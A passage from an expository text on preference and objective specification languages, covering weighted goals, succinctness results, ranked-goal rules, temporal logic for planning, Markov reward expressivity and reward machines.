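Suppose a photographer values a camera body $p$ at 3, a lens $q$ at 2, both together at 10 and neither at 0. The constant is 0, and the weights on $p$ and $q$ are 3 and 2. The weight on "$p$ and $q$" is $10 - 3 - 2 - 0 = 5$, which is what the pair is worth beyond its separate parts. If the pair were worth only 4, the weight would be $-1$, and the two would partly substitute for each other.

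No step leaves any choice, so the weights are unique. A utility function is *k*-additive if every goal with nonzero weight mentions at most $k$ attributes. With 20 attributes and $k = 2$, there are at most 211 weights, while a full table has 1,048,576 entries. The car buyer's function is 2-additive, with a constant of 4 and weights of 12 for minivan, $-4$ for red, $-1$ for bright, 6 for red minivan, and 2 for red with bright. No goal mentions both category and interior, just as her network has no arrow between them.

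### Which restrictions match which utility functions

Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang (2006), in *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, work out what a designer loses by restricting the formulas or the weights. In every row of the table, utility is the sum of the weights of the satisfied formulas. A function is monotonic if making more attributes true never lowers utility.

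| Formulas allowed | Weights | Utility functions the language can state |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | All |
| "And" of unnegated attributes | Any | All |
| "And" of at most *k* unnegated attributes | Any | All *k*-additive ones |
| Single attributes and their negations | Any | All additive ones |
| "Or" of unnegated attributes | Any | All that give 0 when nothing is true |
| Any | Positive | All non-negative ones |
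| "Or" of attributes, negated or not | Positive | Only some non-negative ones |
| "And" and "or", no negation | Positive | All non-negative monotonic ones |
| "Or" of unnegated attributes | Positive | Only monotonic ones with diminishing returns |

Positive weights on "or" formulas cannot express some preferences, such as valuing a pair of skis at 1 and anything less at 0. Any "or" formula about the two skis is true in at least two of the four possible cases, so it is true in at least one case that should be worth 0. A positive weight on the formula would give that case a positive value.

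The monotonic row is useful for a designer whose attributes are goods. If she allows only unnegated formulas and positive weights, no user can accidentally specify that an extra good makes things worse. Users can still express what they need, because "or" can replace negative weights. Suppose $p$ is worth 2, $q$ is worth 5 and the two together are worth 6. With "and" alone, the goal "$p$ and $q$" needs a weight of $-1$. With "or", the goals "$p$ or $q$" at 2, $q$ at 3 and "$p$ and $q$" at 1 give the same values.

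When utility is the largest weight among the satisfied goals, conjunctions with negation can still express every utility function, but conjunctions without it can express only the monotonic ones. "Or" adds nothing, since a goal "$p$ or $q$" worth 5 has the same effect as separate goals $p$ and $q$ worth 5 each.

### A formal measure of length

Several rows of the table allow the same utility functions but may need specifications of very different lengths. To compare them, Chevaleyre and colleagues measure the size of a specification by adding up the lengths of its formulas. Suppose $L$ and $L'$ are two languages that can state the same utility functions. Then $L'$ is at least as succinct as $L$ if there are a translation $f$ from $L$ to $L'$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every specification $G$ in $L$,

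1. $f(G)$ states the same utility function as $G$;
2. $\text{size}(f(G)) \le p(\text{size}(G))$.

If this holds in only one direction, one language is strictly more succinct than the other. If it holds in neither, they are incomparable.

Under this definition, a translation can square the number of symbols, for example from 100 to 10,000, and still pass, because squaring is a polynomial. It fails only if the length grows faster than any polynomial. The definition also requires only that a translation exist, and a program may take a very long time to find it.

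Comparing succinctness takes more care when the languages can express different things, so Uckelman and Endriss compare them over a named class of utility functions. Comparing each pair of languages on whatever functions they share can give circular results. They give an example of four languages, each at least as succinct as the one before and two of them strictly more so, in which the fourth is still only as succinct as the first.

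### None of twenty defects

Suppose a flat-hunter gives one point to any flat with none of $n$ defects, such as damp, street noise and a broken lift. If she can use negation, she needs only one goal, "not damp and not noisy and …", which mentions each defect once.

Now suppose the language has "and" but no negation. The procedure above fixes every weight:

- The constant is 1, because a flat with no defects is worth 1.
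- Each single defect gets $-1$, to bring the flat down to 0.
- A flat with two defects now has $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, so each pair gets $+1$.
- A flat with three defects has $1 - 3 + 3 = 1$, so each triple gets $-1$.

In general, a set of $k$ defects gets $(-1)^k$. These weights are correct because, for a flat with $k \ge 1$ defects, they add up to

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{k}{j} (-1)^j = (1-1)^k = 0.$$

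The weights are unique and all nonzero, so the flat-hunter needs all $2^n$ goals. For 20 defects, that is 1,048,576 goals instead of one.

The two languages have the same expressive power because negative weights can replace negation. The flat-hunter can't restrict the point to flats without damp, but she can give it to every flat and subtract it from the damp ones. If she also subtracts it from noisy flats, a flat that is both damp and noisy loses the point twice, so she has to give one back, and a third defect requires further corrections. Equal expressive power requires only that the number of corrections be finite, however large.

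If the language has "or", the flat-hunter needs only two goals even without negation. One gives every flat a point, and the other subtracts a point from any flat that is "damp or noisy or …". The exponential gap is therefore between conjunctions with and without negation. Chevaleyre and colleagues conjecture that negation also makes the language strictly more succinct when formulas can combine "and" and "or" freely.

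Other simple preferences over 20 features are shorter to state in other languages. The table gives the number of goals or, for an explicit list, the number of outcomes with nonzero utility. Where the number is small, that many are enough to state the preference, and where it is large, at least that many are needed. The last column leaves out the default of 0 for outcomes that satisfy no goal.

| One point for having | List of outcomes | Sum, "and" only | Sum, "and" with "not" | Maximum, "and" only |
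|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of the features | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 | can't state it |
| exactly one | 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | can't state it |
| at least one | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 2 | 20 |
| each feature | 1,048,575 | 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

Chevaleyre and colleagues point out that plain lists and sums of unnegated conjunctions are incomparable, since each is far shorter than the other for some preferences. Sums and maxima of unnegated conjunctions are incomparable too. A maximum needs at least one goal for every different utility value, which makes it unsuitable for counting things up. Uckelman and Endriss conclude that the better choice depends on which utility functions people are likely to have.

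### Ranked goals

Many people can say which of their goals matter more but would struggle to put numbers on them. With ranked goals, they only have to give the order of importance. Each goal has a rank, with 1 for the most important, and goals may share a rank. Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004), in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, describe three common rules for turning such goals into a preference order.

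- Best-out compares the most important goal that each outcome violates. The outcome with the less important violation is better.
- Discrimin first discards the goals on which the outcomes agree. It then compares the most important goal that only the one outcome satisfies with the most important goal that only the other satisfies. If these have the same rank, the outcomes are incomparable.
- Leximin counts how many goals of rank 1 each outcome satisfies. If the counts are equal it moves on to rank 2, and so on until it finds a difference.

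Suppose the car buyer gives rank 1 to "minivan" and rank 2 to both her other goals, the right exterior for the category and the right interior for the exterior.

| Rule | Resulting order | Cars in the same braces |
|---|---|---|
| Best-out | $t1 \succ \{t2, t3, t4\} \succ \{t5, t6, t7, t8\}$ | tie |
| Discrimin | $t1 \succ \{t2, t4\} \succ t3 \succ t8 \succ \{t5, t7\} \succ t6$ | are incomparable |
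| Leximin | $t1 \succ \{t2, t4\} \succ t3 \succ t8 \succ \{t5, t7\} \succ t6$ | tie |

Best-out ignores everything below the first failure. If the dealer has only SUVs, best-out can't rank t8 above t6, although t8 satisfies both of the buyer's remaining goals and t6 satisfies neither. Discrimin and leximin give the same strict preferences here, but they would differ if the buyer had a third goal of rank 2. Leximin would then rank a minivan that satisfied two of the three above a minivan that satisfied only the other one, while discrimin would leave the two minivans unranked.

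None of the rules lets less important goals make up for missing a more important one. A program can get the same effect with weights if each goal outweighs all the less important ones combined. For example, weights of 3, 1 and 1 reproduce the leximin order, where t3 scores 3 points and t8 scores 2.

The priority can also be written inside the formula. *Lexicographic Logic* (Charalambidis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2020) adds a connective $\gg$ to ordinary logic. The formula "electric $\gg$ fast" ranks cars that are both electric and fast first, then those that are only electric, then those that are only fast, then the rest. If the car buyer ranks the right exterior above the right interior, "minivan $\gg$ (right exterior $\gg$ right interior)" ranks all eight cars without ties.

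Another kind of language uses statements of the form "if $C$, then ideally $G$", meaning that $G$ holds in all the best outcomes in which $C$ holds. Many orders usually fit such statements. System Z is one way to choose among them. It gives more specific statements higher priority and then applies best-out. Suppose a diner says "ideally red wine" and "with fish, ideally white". The statement about fish has higher priority, so red wine with fish comes last and red wine without fish comes first. White wine with fish ties with white wine without it, since both violate only the general statement.

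### Comparing the languages for orders

Coste-Marquis and colleagues first establish which preference orders each language can express. Penalties (weights on violated goals), best-out, leximin and System Z can express every complete preference order but no partial ones. Discrimin and ceteris paribus statements can express partial orders as well. The table shows some of their results on translating between these languages. "Yes" means a translation of polynomial length always exists.

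| From \ to | Penalties | Best-out | Leximin | Discrimin | Ceteris paribus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | yes | no | open | no* | no |
| Best-out | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leximin | yes | no | yes | no* | no |
| Discrimin | can't state all | can't state all | can't state all | yes | no |
| Ceteris paribus | can't state all | can't state all | can't state all | no* | yes |

The starred results hold only if every formula in the translation is a series of "or" clauses joined by "and". "Open" means that Coste-Marquis and colleagues had no answer in 2004.

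Best-out is the least succinct language in the table, because it can distinguish only one grade of outcome per rank, plus one for outcomes that violate no goals. With 20 goals, it has at most 21 grades. Leximin can rank all 1,048,576 outcomes of 20 yes-or-no attributes without ties by giving each attribute its own rank. No language in the map is the most succinct, because each has at least one other language that can't always be translated into it at polynomial length.

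The preference that separates discrimin from ceteris paribus statements is a strange one, in which someone is indifferent between each outcome and its exact opposite, where every attribute has the other value, and can't compare any other outcomes. With 20 attributes, discrimin can express this preference with 38 goals of equal rank. Each neighbouring pair of attributes has two goals, one that they have the same value and one that they differ. An outcome and its opposite satisfy the same goals, while any other two outcomes each satisfy a goal that the other violates. Ceteris paribus needs a separate statement for each of the 524,288 pairs of opposites, because a statement that covered two pairs would also express indifference between outcomes from different pairs.

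Some of the negative results disappear if the user may define new terms, because the user can then name a long, repeated formula once and reuse the name. Coste-Marquis and colleagues report that, with definitions, leximin has short translations into both discrimin and ceteris paribus statements, and discrimin has one into ceteris paribus statements. A practical language would presumably allow definitions, so these gaps matter less to a designer than they appear to in the table.

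### Longer and shorter conditional statements

Specifications in conditional languages vary in length for similar reasons. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, start from a generalised form of CP-theory statements, which can let listed attributes vary freely. They show that three common restrictions can each make specifications exponentially longer.

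The first restriction allows only "and" in conditions. Suppose a buyer wants to skip the extended warranty if a car passes ten checks, each of which it can pass in two ways. She could say this in one statement using "or", but with only "and" she needs a separate statement for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways of passing all ten.

Another restriction removes the list of attributes that can vary freely. "Safe over unsafe, whatever the other ten attributes" can then no longer be written as a single statement. On each of the ten attributes, the safe car and the unsafe one may agree or differ in either direction, so fully replacing the original statement takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ statements.

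CP-nets require a table row for every combination of parent values. If the buyer wants to skip the warranty only when ten attributes are all satisfactory, a CP-net needs 1,024 rows to express this, while eleven statements are enough, one for the case where all ten are satisfactory and one for each attribute that might not be.

Fargier, Mengel and Mengin (2024), in *An extended knowledge compilation map*, extend the comparison to generalised additive utilities, which are sums of overlapping tables. Neither kind of language can fully replace the other, because sums of tables can't leave outcomes incomparable, as conditional statements can, but they alone can express how strongly one outcome is preferred to another.

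### What a short specification costs

With weighted goals, comparing two outcomes is easy but finding the best one is hard, which is the reverse of acyclic CP-nets. To compare two outcomes, the program only has to check which formulas are true of each and add up the weights.

Chevaleyre and colleagues show that deciding whether any outcome reaches a given utility is NP-complete for unrestricted goals, even when all weights are positive and each goal is an "or" of at most two attributes or their negations. The problem is easy if each goal is a single attribute or its negation, since the program can settle each attribute separately. It is also easy if all weights are positive and no goal contains a negation, but the solution is then to make every attribute true, which doesn't help a buyer with a limited budget.

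Taking the maximum makes the highest possible utility trivial to find, because it is the largest weight in the specification, provided that each goal is achievable. Finding an outcome with that utility is easy if the goal's formula is a plain conjunction, but can be hard if the formula is complicated. The advantage disappears when several people share a set of goods, because choosing the division with the highest total utility is NP-complete even if every goal names at most two goods and every weight is 0 or 1.

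It can also be hard to tell whether two short specifications mean the same thing. Fargier and Mengin prove that this is hard for conditional statements with general formulas as conditions, whereas CP-nets have a quick test. Languages of weighted goals differ in the same way. In the language without negation or "or", each utility function has exactly one set of non-zero weights, so a program can compare the lists of weighted goals. If any formula is allowed, two goals with equal weights can look different and still be logically equivalent, and no known method detects this quickly in every case.

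Still, a language that takes more computation doesn't always give shorter descriptions. Comparing two outcomes is PSPACE-hard for ceteris paribus statements and takes polynomial time for discrimin, yet some preference orders are exponentially longer when written as ceteris paribus statements than in discrimin. A designer who accepts slower comparisons may not get shorter descriptions in return if her users' preferences suit the faster language.

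Fargier and Mengin compile the user's short statements into a form that may be much longer but can be queried quickly. One such form is a lexicographic preference tree, in which the program compares two outcomes by following a single branch to the first point where they differ.

### Whether shorter is easier for people

All these theorems concern worst cases. A single family of preferences is enough to prove that one language sometimes needs exponentially longer expressions than another, even if nobody has such preferences. Someone could easily want a flat with none of 20 defects, but is unlikely to be indifferent between every outcome and its opposite. The theorems don't show how often each kind of preference occurs, so we can't use them to work out which language would be more concise on average for actual users.

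They do set a lower limit on effort. Nobody can enter a million goals, and Coste-Marquis and colleagues note that a program that questions the user may need exponential time in one language and only polynomial time in a more succinct one. With far fewer goals, length is a poor guide. The car buyer's three goals mention attributes nine times when written with "and", "or" and "not", while the version without "or" and "not" mentions them only seven times. But that shorter version gives red $-4$ points and makes up for it with 6 points for a red minivan. A buyer checking it could easily conclude that the program had recorded her as disliking red.

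There is little evidence about what people find easy. Coste-Marquis and colleagues say logical languages are easy to read and similar to the way people express preferences in ordinary language, but their paper contains only theorems, with no user tests. Chevaleyre and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether a language is close to how people know and express their preferences, and in 2006 they thought researchers had rarely studied it.

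Lang (2004), in *Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote*, is more doubtful. His example is a group choosing a common menu of four items, each with six options, for a total of 1,296 menus. A voter can easily say that she wants risotto first unless the main course is vegetable curry, in which case she prefers smoked salmon. But Lang thinks it is often unreasonable to expect her to turn all such preferences into complex logical formulas without help, and that the result might well be incomplete or inconsistent. He favours programs that find relevant questions to ask her until her preferences are complete and consistent. She then doesn't have to write the formulas herself, so their length mainly affects storage and computation.

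## Stating preferences about behaviour over time

Unlike a car or a menu, which has all its attributes at once, an agent that acts in steps produces a sequence of events. Its user may care about the order and timing of those events as well as the outcome. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) uses the running example of Claire, who is tired and wants to be at home and fed. She can cook, order a takeaway or go to a restaurant. Every successful plan achieves her goal, so the goal alone can't be used to choose between them. But she would rather not drive in the snow or wait long for her food.

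A designer could try to solve this by adding attributes that record the past, such as "has driven in snow". Schaub, Delgrande and Tompits, in *A General Framework for Expressing Preferences in Causal Reasoning and Planning*, point out that this always works for actions, because each action can have an attribute that becomes true once someone performs it. "Dinner before the film" can also be expressed this way, with one attribute for dinner and one for the film at each time point. But with ten time points, this preference needs 20 extra yes-or-no attributes. And if a delivery robot has no fixed retirement date, there is no final state to attach the attributes to.

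The alternative is to treat the whole history, the sequence of states and actions, as the outcome. There are too many histories to compare one by one, so the user again needs general statements about preferences.

### Always, eventually, next and until

Temporal logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". A formula is true or false at a point in a sequence, depending on what happens from that point on.

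- "Always $p$" is true if $p$ holds now and at every later point.
- "Eventually $p$" is true if $p$ holds now or at some later point.
- "Next $p$" is true if there is a next point and $p$ holds there.
- "$p$ until $q$", with strong until, is true if $q$ holds now or later and $p$ holds at every point before that.
- "$p$ until $q$", with weak until, is also true if $q$ never holds, as long as $p$ holds throughout.

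The car buyer's rule, "always have the car serviced before a long trip", can be written with these operators. Before the first trip, the condition is "no trip until service". The same condition has to start again after each trip, which gives

$$\text{always}\,(\text{trip} \rightarrow \text{next}\,(\text{no trip until service})).$$

Suppose her five weeks look like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
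|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | none | service | trip | none | trip |

The first trip, in week 3, is fine because the service in week 2 comes before it. But the formula is false, because after that trip "no trip until service" has to hold from week 4, and the next trip comes in week 5 with no service in between.

If she stays at home in week 5, weeks 4 and 5 contain neither a trip nor a service. The formula is then true under weak until but false under strong until, which requires a service after every trip even if she never drives anywhere again. She surely means weak until, but the person or program translating her sentence has to notice the difference.

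The end of the sequence causes another problem. If she has the car serviced in week 4 and leaves in week 5, she has followed her rule. But the formula is false, because the trip is in the last week, when any statement beginning with "next" is false. The condition "if there is a next week" has to be added. This problem doesn't arise in standard temporal logic, where sequences never end.

### Claire's dinner in four layers

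Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith build their preference language in four layers, adapting an earlier one by Tran Cao Son and Enrico Pontelli.

The first layer, which Son and Pontelli called basic desires, consists of statements that are true or false of a plan. These statements can be about facts, actions and the final state, and can combine them with the temporal operators. Examples are "the kitchen is clean at the end" and "Claire never drives while it is snowing". A fact outside any temporal operator refers to the start, so "Claire has the ingredients for spaghetti" means she has them before she does anything.

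The second layer ranks alternatives and gives each a number between 0 (ideal) and 1 (worst). A plan gets the number of the first alternative it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none. Claire has two such rankings:

- food: spaghetti 0, pizza 0.4, crêpes 0.5;
- effort: takeaway 0, cooking without leaving home 0.2, a restaurant 0.7, cooking after a trip to the shop 0.9.

The third layer adds conditions and the connectives "and" and "or". Joining preferences with "and" gives the worst of their scores, and joining them with "or" gives the best. A conditional preference gets 0, the ideal score, if its condition is false.

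The fourth layer combines several preferences into one ranking of plans. Claire can order the preferences by importance, add up their numerical scores, or use leximin, which counts how many preferences receive each score, starting with the perfect score, instead of counting satisfied goals.

Four possible plans score as follows:

| Plan | Food | Effort | Food "and" effort | Food "or" effort | Sum |
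|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Shop, then cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Order pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If food matters more than effort, the restaurant ranks first and the crêpes last. Pizza ranks first by both sum and leximin. The sum ties the crêpes with the restaurant and puts the shopping trip last, while leximin puts the crêpes last because they are the only plan without a perfect score for anything.

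A conditional preference needs care when the plan can affect whether the condition holds. "If Claire starts with the ingredients for something she can make, she prefers to stay in and cook" is harmless, because no plan can change what she starts with. But if she says "if I go to a restaurant, I want dessert", every plan that avoids restaurants gets a perfect score, and the program may keep her at home for that reason alone. To prevent this, she would also have to state how much she likes restaurants.

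The language also ranks every pair of plans, at worst as a tie, so Claire can't leave two plans incomparable.

The program searches for a good plan by adding one action at a time and rewriting the formulas to describe what still has to happen. For example, "eventually service" stays the same after a step without a service and becomes "true" after a step with one. For a planning problem with finitely many yes-or-no facts, checking a given plan against a first-layer formula takes polynomial time. Deciding whether any plan satisfies the formula is NP-complete if the plan's length has a polynomial limit, and PSPACE-complete otherwise.

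### Penalties, and comparisons of two histories

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard input language for planning programs. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long added preferences to it in PDDL3, which the International Planning Competition used in 2006. Users can write constraints as formulas about time and mark them as soft. A plan may violate a soft constraint but incurs a penalty for doing so, and the program minimises the total penalty, as in the weighted-goal approach.

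Suppose Claire sets a penalty of 5 for driving, 3 for not eating spaghetti and 1 for a dirty kitchen at the end. Ordering pizza then has a total penalty of 3, as does making the crêpes and washing up. Going to the restaurant has a total of 5, and shopping for spaghetti and leaving the dishes has a total of 6. To break the tie in favour of pizza, she can add a penalty of 1 for eating neither spaghetti nor pizza.

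PDDL3 has ready-made operators such as "always", "at most once" and "sometime before", but a user can't nest them, which rules out the car buyer's formula. PDDL3 allows "a service sometime before each trip", but this is too weak because the single service in week 2 comes before both of her trips. She could instead add an attribute, "serviced since the last trip", and require it to hold whenever she sets off.

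Schaub and colleagues instead write formulas about two histories at once, a lower-ranked $H_l$ and a higher-ranked $H_h$. The formula

$$(h: \exists i\, f(i)) \wedge (l: \forall i\, \neg f(i))$$

ranks $H_h$ above $H_l$ if $f$ is true at some time in $H_h$ and never in $H_l$. The advantage is clearest for preferences about timing. In one of their examples, a monkey would like a spoon before its soup or, failing that, as soon as possible afterwards. A formula about two histories can compare the two delays directly. Claire's language would need a separate alternative for each possible delay.

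However, the resulting relation may lack even basic properties such as transitivity, and the designer has to choose a method for picking the best histories. Checking a formula on a given pair of histories takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any pair satisfies it is PSPACE-complete.

### One number for each state and action

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and giving it numerical rewards. The usual way to specify what the agent should do is a reward function $R(s, a)$, with one number for each state $s$ and action $a$. It is a Markov reward function, meaning that the reward depends only on the present step and not on earlier ones. A history is worth

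$$R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and one policy is better than another if its expected total is higher.

This vocabulary is primitive but very compact. With 100 states and four actions, 400 numbers, one for each state-action pair, are enough to rank all $4^{100} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{60}$ policies that choose one fixed action per state.

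*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the reward function and the discount factor as a pair because together they determine the ranking of histories. For example, a reward of 2 in ten steps is worth about 0.70 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 1.20 with $\gamma = 0.95$, so an immediate reward of 1 ranks higher only in the first case.

Rewards for progress can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In an example from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a runner training for a marathon rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. She then earns the most reward by alternating slow and fast days for ever. To prevent this, she has to penalise getting slower as well. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that, in general, extra rewards are safe if each equals the change in a "potential", a score attached to each state. Leaving a state and returning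 to it then earns no extra reward overall.

### Two aisles and four policies

A reward function adds up a number for each step, just as an additive utility function adds up a number for each attribute. It therefore has the same weakness as the additive function that couldn't express a preference for red minivans and white SUVs.

A warehouse robot might alternate between two aisles and meet a person in each. It can pass on the left or right, and the manager doesn't mind which, as long as the robot chooses the same side in both aisles. There are four policies, LL, RR, LR and RL, where the first letter is the side for aisle 1 and the second is the side for aisle 2. The manager wants only LL and RR to be optimal.

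No reward function of this kind can do it. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for left and right in aisle 1, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ those in aisle 2. The robot is in aisle 1 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in aisle 2 at the steps between. The value of LR, for example, is

$$V(LR) = \frac{l_1 + \gamma r_2}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

Writing out all four values shows that

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL),$$

because each side contains each of the four rewards once. Now suppose LL and RR are both optimal, with value $V$. Then $V(LR)$ and $V(RL)$ add up to $2V$. Neither can be more than $V$, so both equal $V$, and the mixed policies are optimal too.

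The result also holds if the robot's actions affect where it goes next, as long as it visits both aisles under LL and under RR. A policy that is optimal from the start must make a best choice in every state it reaches, since otherwise changing that choice would improve the policy. If LL and RR are both optimal, then left and right are both best choices in both aisles. Any policy that always makes a best choice is optimal, so LR and RL are optimal too.

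The manager can still get acceptable behaviour by rewarding the robot for passing on the left, but she can't convey that passing on the right would be just as good. This matters if, for instance, some of her robots already pass on the right, since the reward function would give them a reason to change.

### How common the problem is

In the example above, the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give the opposite example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where the task is to "always move in the same direction" on a grid, and no Markov reward function expresses it. They consider three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order on policies, and a partial order on histories of a fixed length. For each, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward function.

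An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a particular task has a reward function, provided that the rewards can be any real numbers. It turns the task into linear inequalities between rewards, much as a program can compile statements about cars into a value function, and then either finds a reward function or shows that none exists.

A task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will act in therefore can't rely on having found a reward function for each one separately.

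In their 2021 experiments, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that made all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. Fewer sets had such a function as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward function if the acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest, not equally good. The tasks were random and the environments tiny, so the results don't show how often a real designer would run into the problem.

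A second experiment used a grid of twelve squares with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, agents quickly learned one of them from a reward function that the algorithm had designed. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire specifies a slightly bolder agent, and the policies learned from it came close to the acceptable ones but on average didn't quite match them.

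Abel and Ho restate the 2021 theorem too strongly, as if every finite environment had a task that no Markov reward function can express. In an environment with a single state, a policy is one action, and the designer can give a reward of 1 to the acceptable actions and 0 to the others.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the most systematic comparison. It covers 17 ways to state an objective and determines, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. It compares whole rankings because training often fails to find the best policy, so the order of the other policies also matters.

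Temporal logic and reward functions can each express preferences that the other can't. A temporal formula is either true or false of a history. When nothing is left to chance, it can therefore only divide policies into two groups, whereas a reward function can easily rank three policies from best to worst.

Conversely, a temporal formula can treat a tiny change in behaviour as decisive. For example, a robot told to "never enter the server room" might enter with probability 0.0001 at each step. Over an endless run it will eventually enter, so its chance of satisfying the formula is 0, compared with 1 for a robot that never enters. With a penalty of 1 per entry and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first robot's expected loss is only about 0.01. A reward function can't produce such a jump. The formula suits a manager who regards a single entry as a disaster, but if it is only a nuisance, the penalty is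 a better fit.

Long-run average reward ignores anything that happens only at the beginning. Another method applies a function to the expected total reward and can express the preference "succeed at least half the time, and more doesn't matter". Some methods at the top of the comparison can express everything that the methods below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these top methods is practical to optimise in general. Their results cover only policies that choose actions based only on the current state, and some of the results depend on arbitrary functions that nobody would write down.

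Using several reward functions removes the difficulty with the two aisles. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that, for any set of policies that choose one fixed action per state, some collection of reward functions picks out that set. A policy is acceptable if its total under each reward function reaches a given minimum. Two reward functions are enough for the warehouse. The first gives a point for passing on the left in aisle 1 and takes away $1/\gamma$ points for doing so in aisle 2, which cancels the discount. The second has the opposite signs. Only LL and RR have totals of at least zero under both.

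### Reward machines

Another remedy is to let rewards depend on the past, with a limited memory. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a reward machine as a finite state machine that specifies a reward function. As *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) sets out the definition, the machine has

- a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state;
- a labelling function, which lists the relevant events at each step, such as "has picked up the mail";
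- a transition function, which uses those events to determine the next machine state;
- a reward function for each machine state.

*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a mail-delivery robot that needs two machine states. Nothing earns a reward in the first state, and picking up the mail moves the machine to the second. The designer can then reward reaching the office only in the second state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses a longer task of the same type, in which an agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three subtasks in the right order.

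Expressing the warehouse manager's preference takes a machine with three states: the robot has not passed anyone yet, it last passed someone on the left, or it last passed someone on the right. The robot loses a point whenever it changes sides, so LL and RR score 0, and LR and RL score −1.

The agent observes the machine's state along with its surroundings. If the mail robot can be in 100 places, it now has 200 situations to learn about, because being at the office with the mail is different from being there without it. The reward again depends only on the present step, so ordinary learning algorithms work. The agent can also use the machine's structure to divide the task into stages. Toro Icarte and Klassen reported in 2020 that this led to faster learning and better policies in both small discrete tasks and continuous ones.

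Reward machines can express loops, sequences and conditions, but their memory is finite. If a robot must deliver exactly as many parcels as it has collected, the reward machine needs a state for every possible number of parcels, so that number must have an upper limit.

### From a formula to a machine

A designer can write a temporal formula and have a program compile it into a machine, rather than designing the machine by hand. The compiler can use the same rewriting as the dinner planner, with one machine state for each description of what still has to happen. The car buyer's rule needs only three states: "needs a service", "ready for a trip" and "rule broken". A service moves the machine from "needs a service" to "ready for a trip", and a trip moves it back. A trip without a fresh service moves it to "rule broken", where it stays. The designer attaches a penalty to the move into "rule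 broken".

Most formulas that people write give small machines, but in the worst case the number of machine states grows double-exponentially with the length of the formula. Suppose a robot reads a series of labels, each with $n$ black or white squares, and has to recognise whether the final label has appeared before. A short formula can require some earlier label to match the last one square by square. But a machine that reads the labels one at a time has to keep track of which ones it has already read, and the $2^n$ possible labels give $2^{2^n}$ possible sets. With five squares, that is 32 labels and 4,294,967,296 sets. A designer can often avoid this growth by splitting the requirement into several small formulas or limiting what the agent has to remember.

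Compilation can also change what the formula means. A formula is equally false whether the robot breaks the rule at step 1 or step 50. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 1 at step 50 counts for only 0.005 at the start, so the robot would accept it in exchange for almost any immediate gain. Subramani and colleagues prove that neither temporal logic nor reward machines can express every ranking that the other can. Reward machines are more expressive than Markov rewards, but temporal logic by itself can't express some rankings that Markov rewards can. Abel and Ho's table of goal languages obscures this difference by listing temporal logic as more expressive than Markov rewards, with reward machines as the source.

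### Is a single reward enough after all?

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether this is true depends on what the reward is allowed to take into account, so the examples above do not necessarily refute it.

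They start with preferences between lotteries over finite histories and assume the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Preferences are complete and transitive. Mixing both options with the same third option doesn't reverse a preference. And if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ better than $C$, some lottery between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. These axioms guarantee a utility $u(h)$ for each history $h$. The reward for a further event $t$ can then simply be the change in utility,

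$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h).$$

These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history, because all the other terms cancel. A single reward function is therefore always enough if it can depend on everything that has happened so far.

Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom for the reward to depend only on the latest event. It requires that putting the same event $t$ before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which depends only on $t$ and is never negative. Starting with the same event can therefore shrink a preference but never reverse it. The warehouse manager's preferences break this axiom because the manager prefers passing on the same side in aisle 2 as in aisle 1, whichever side that was.

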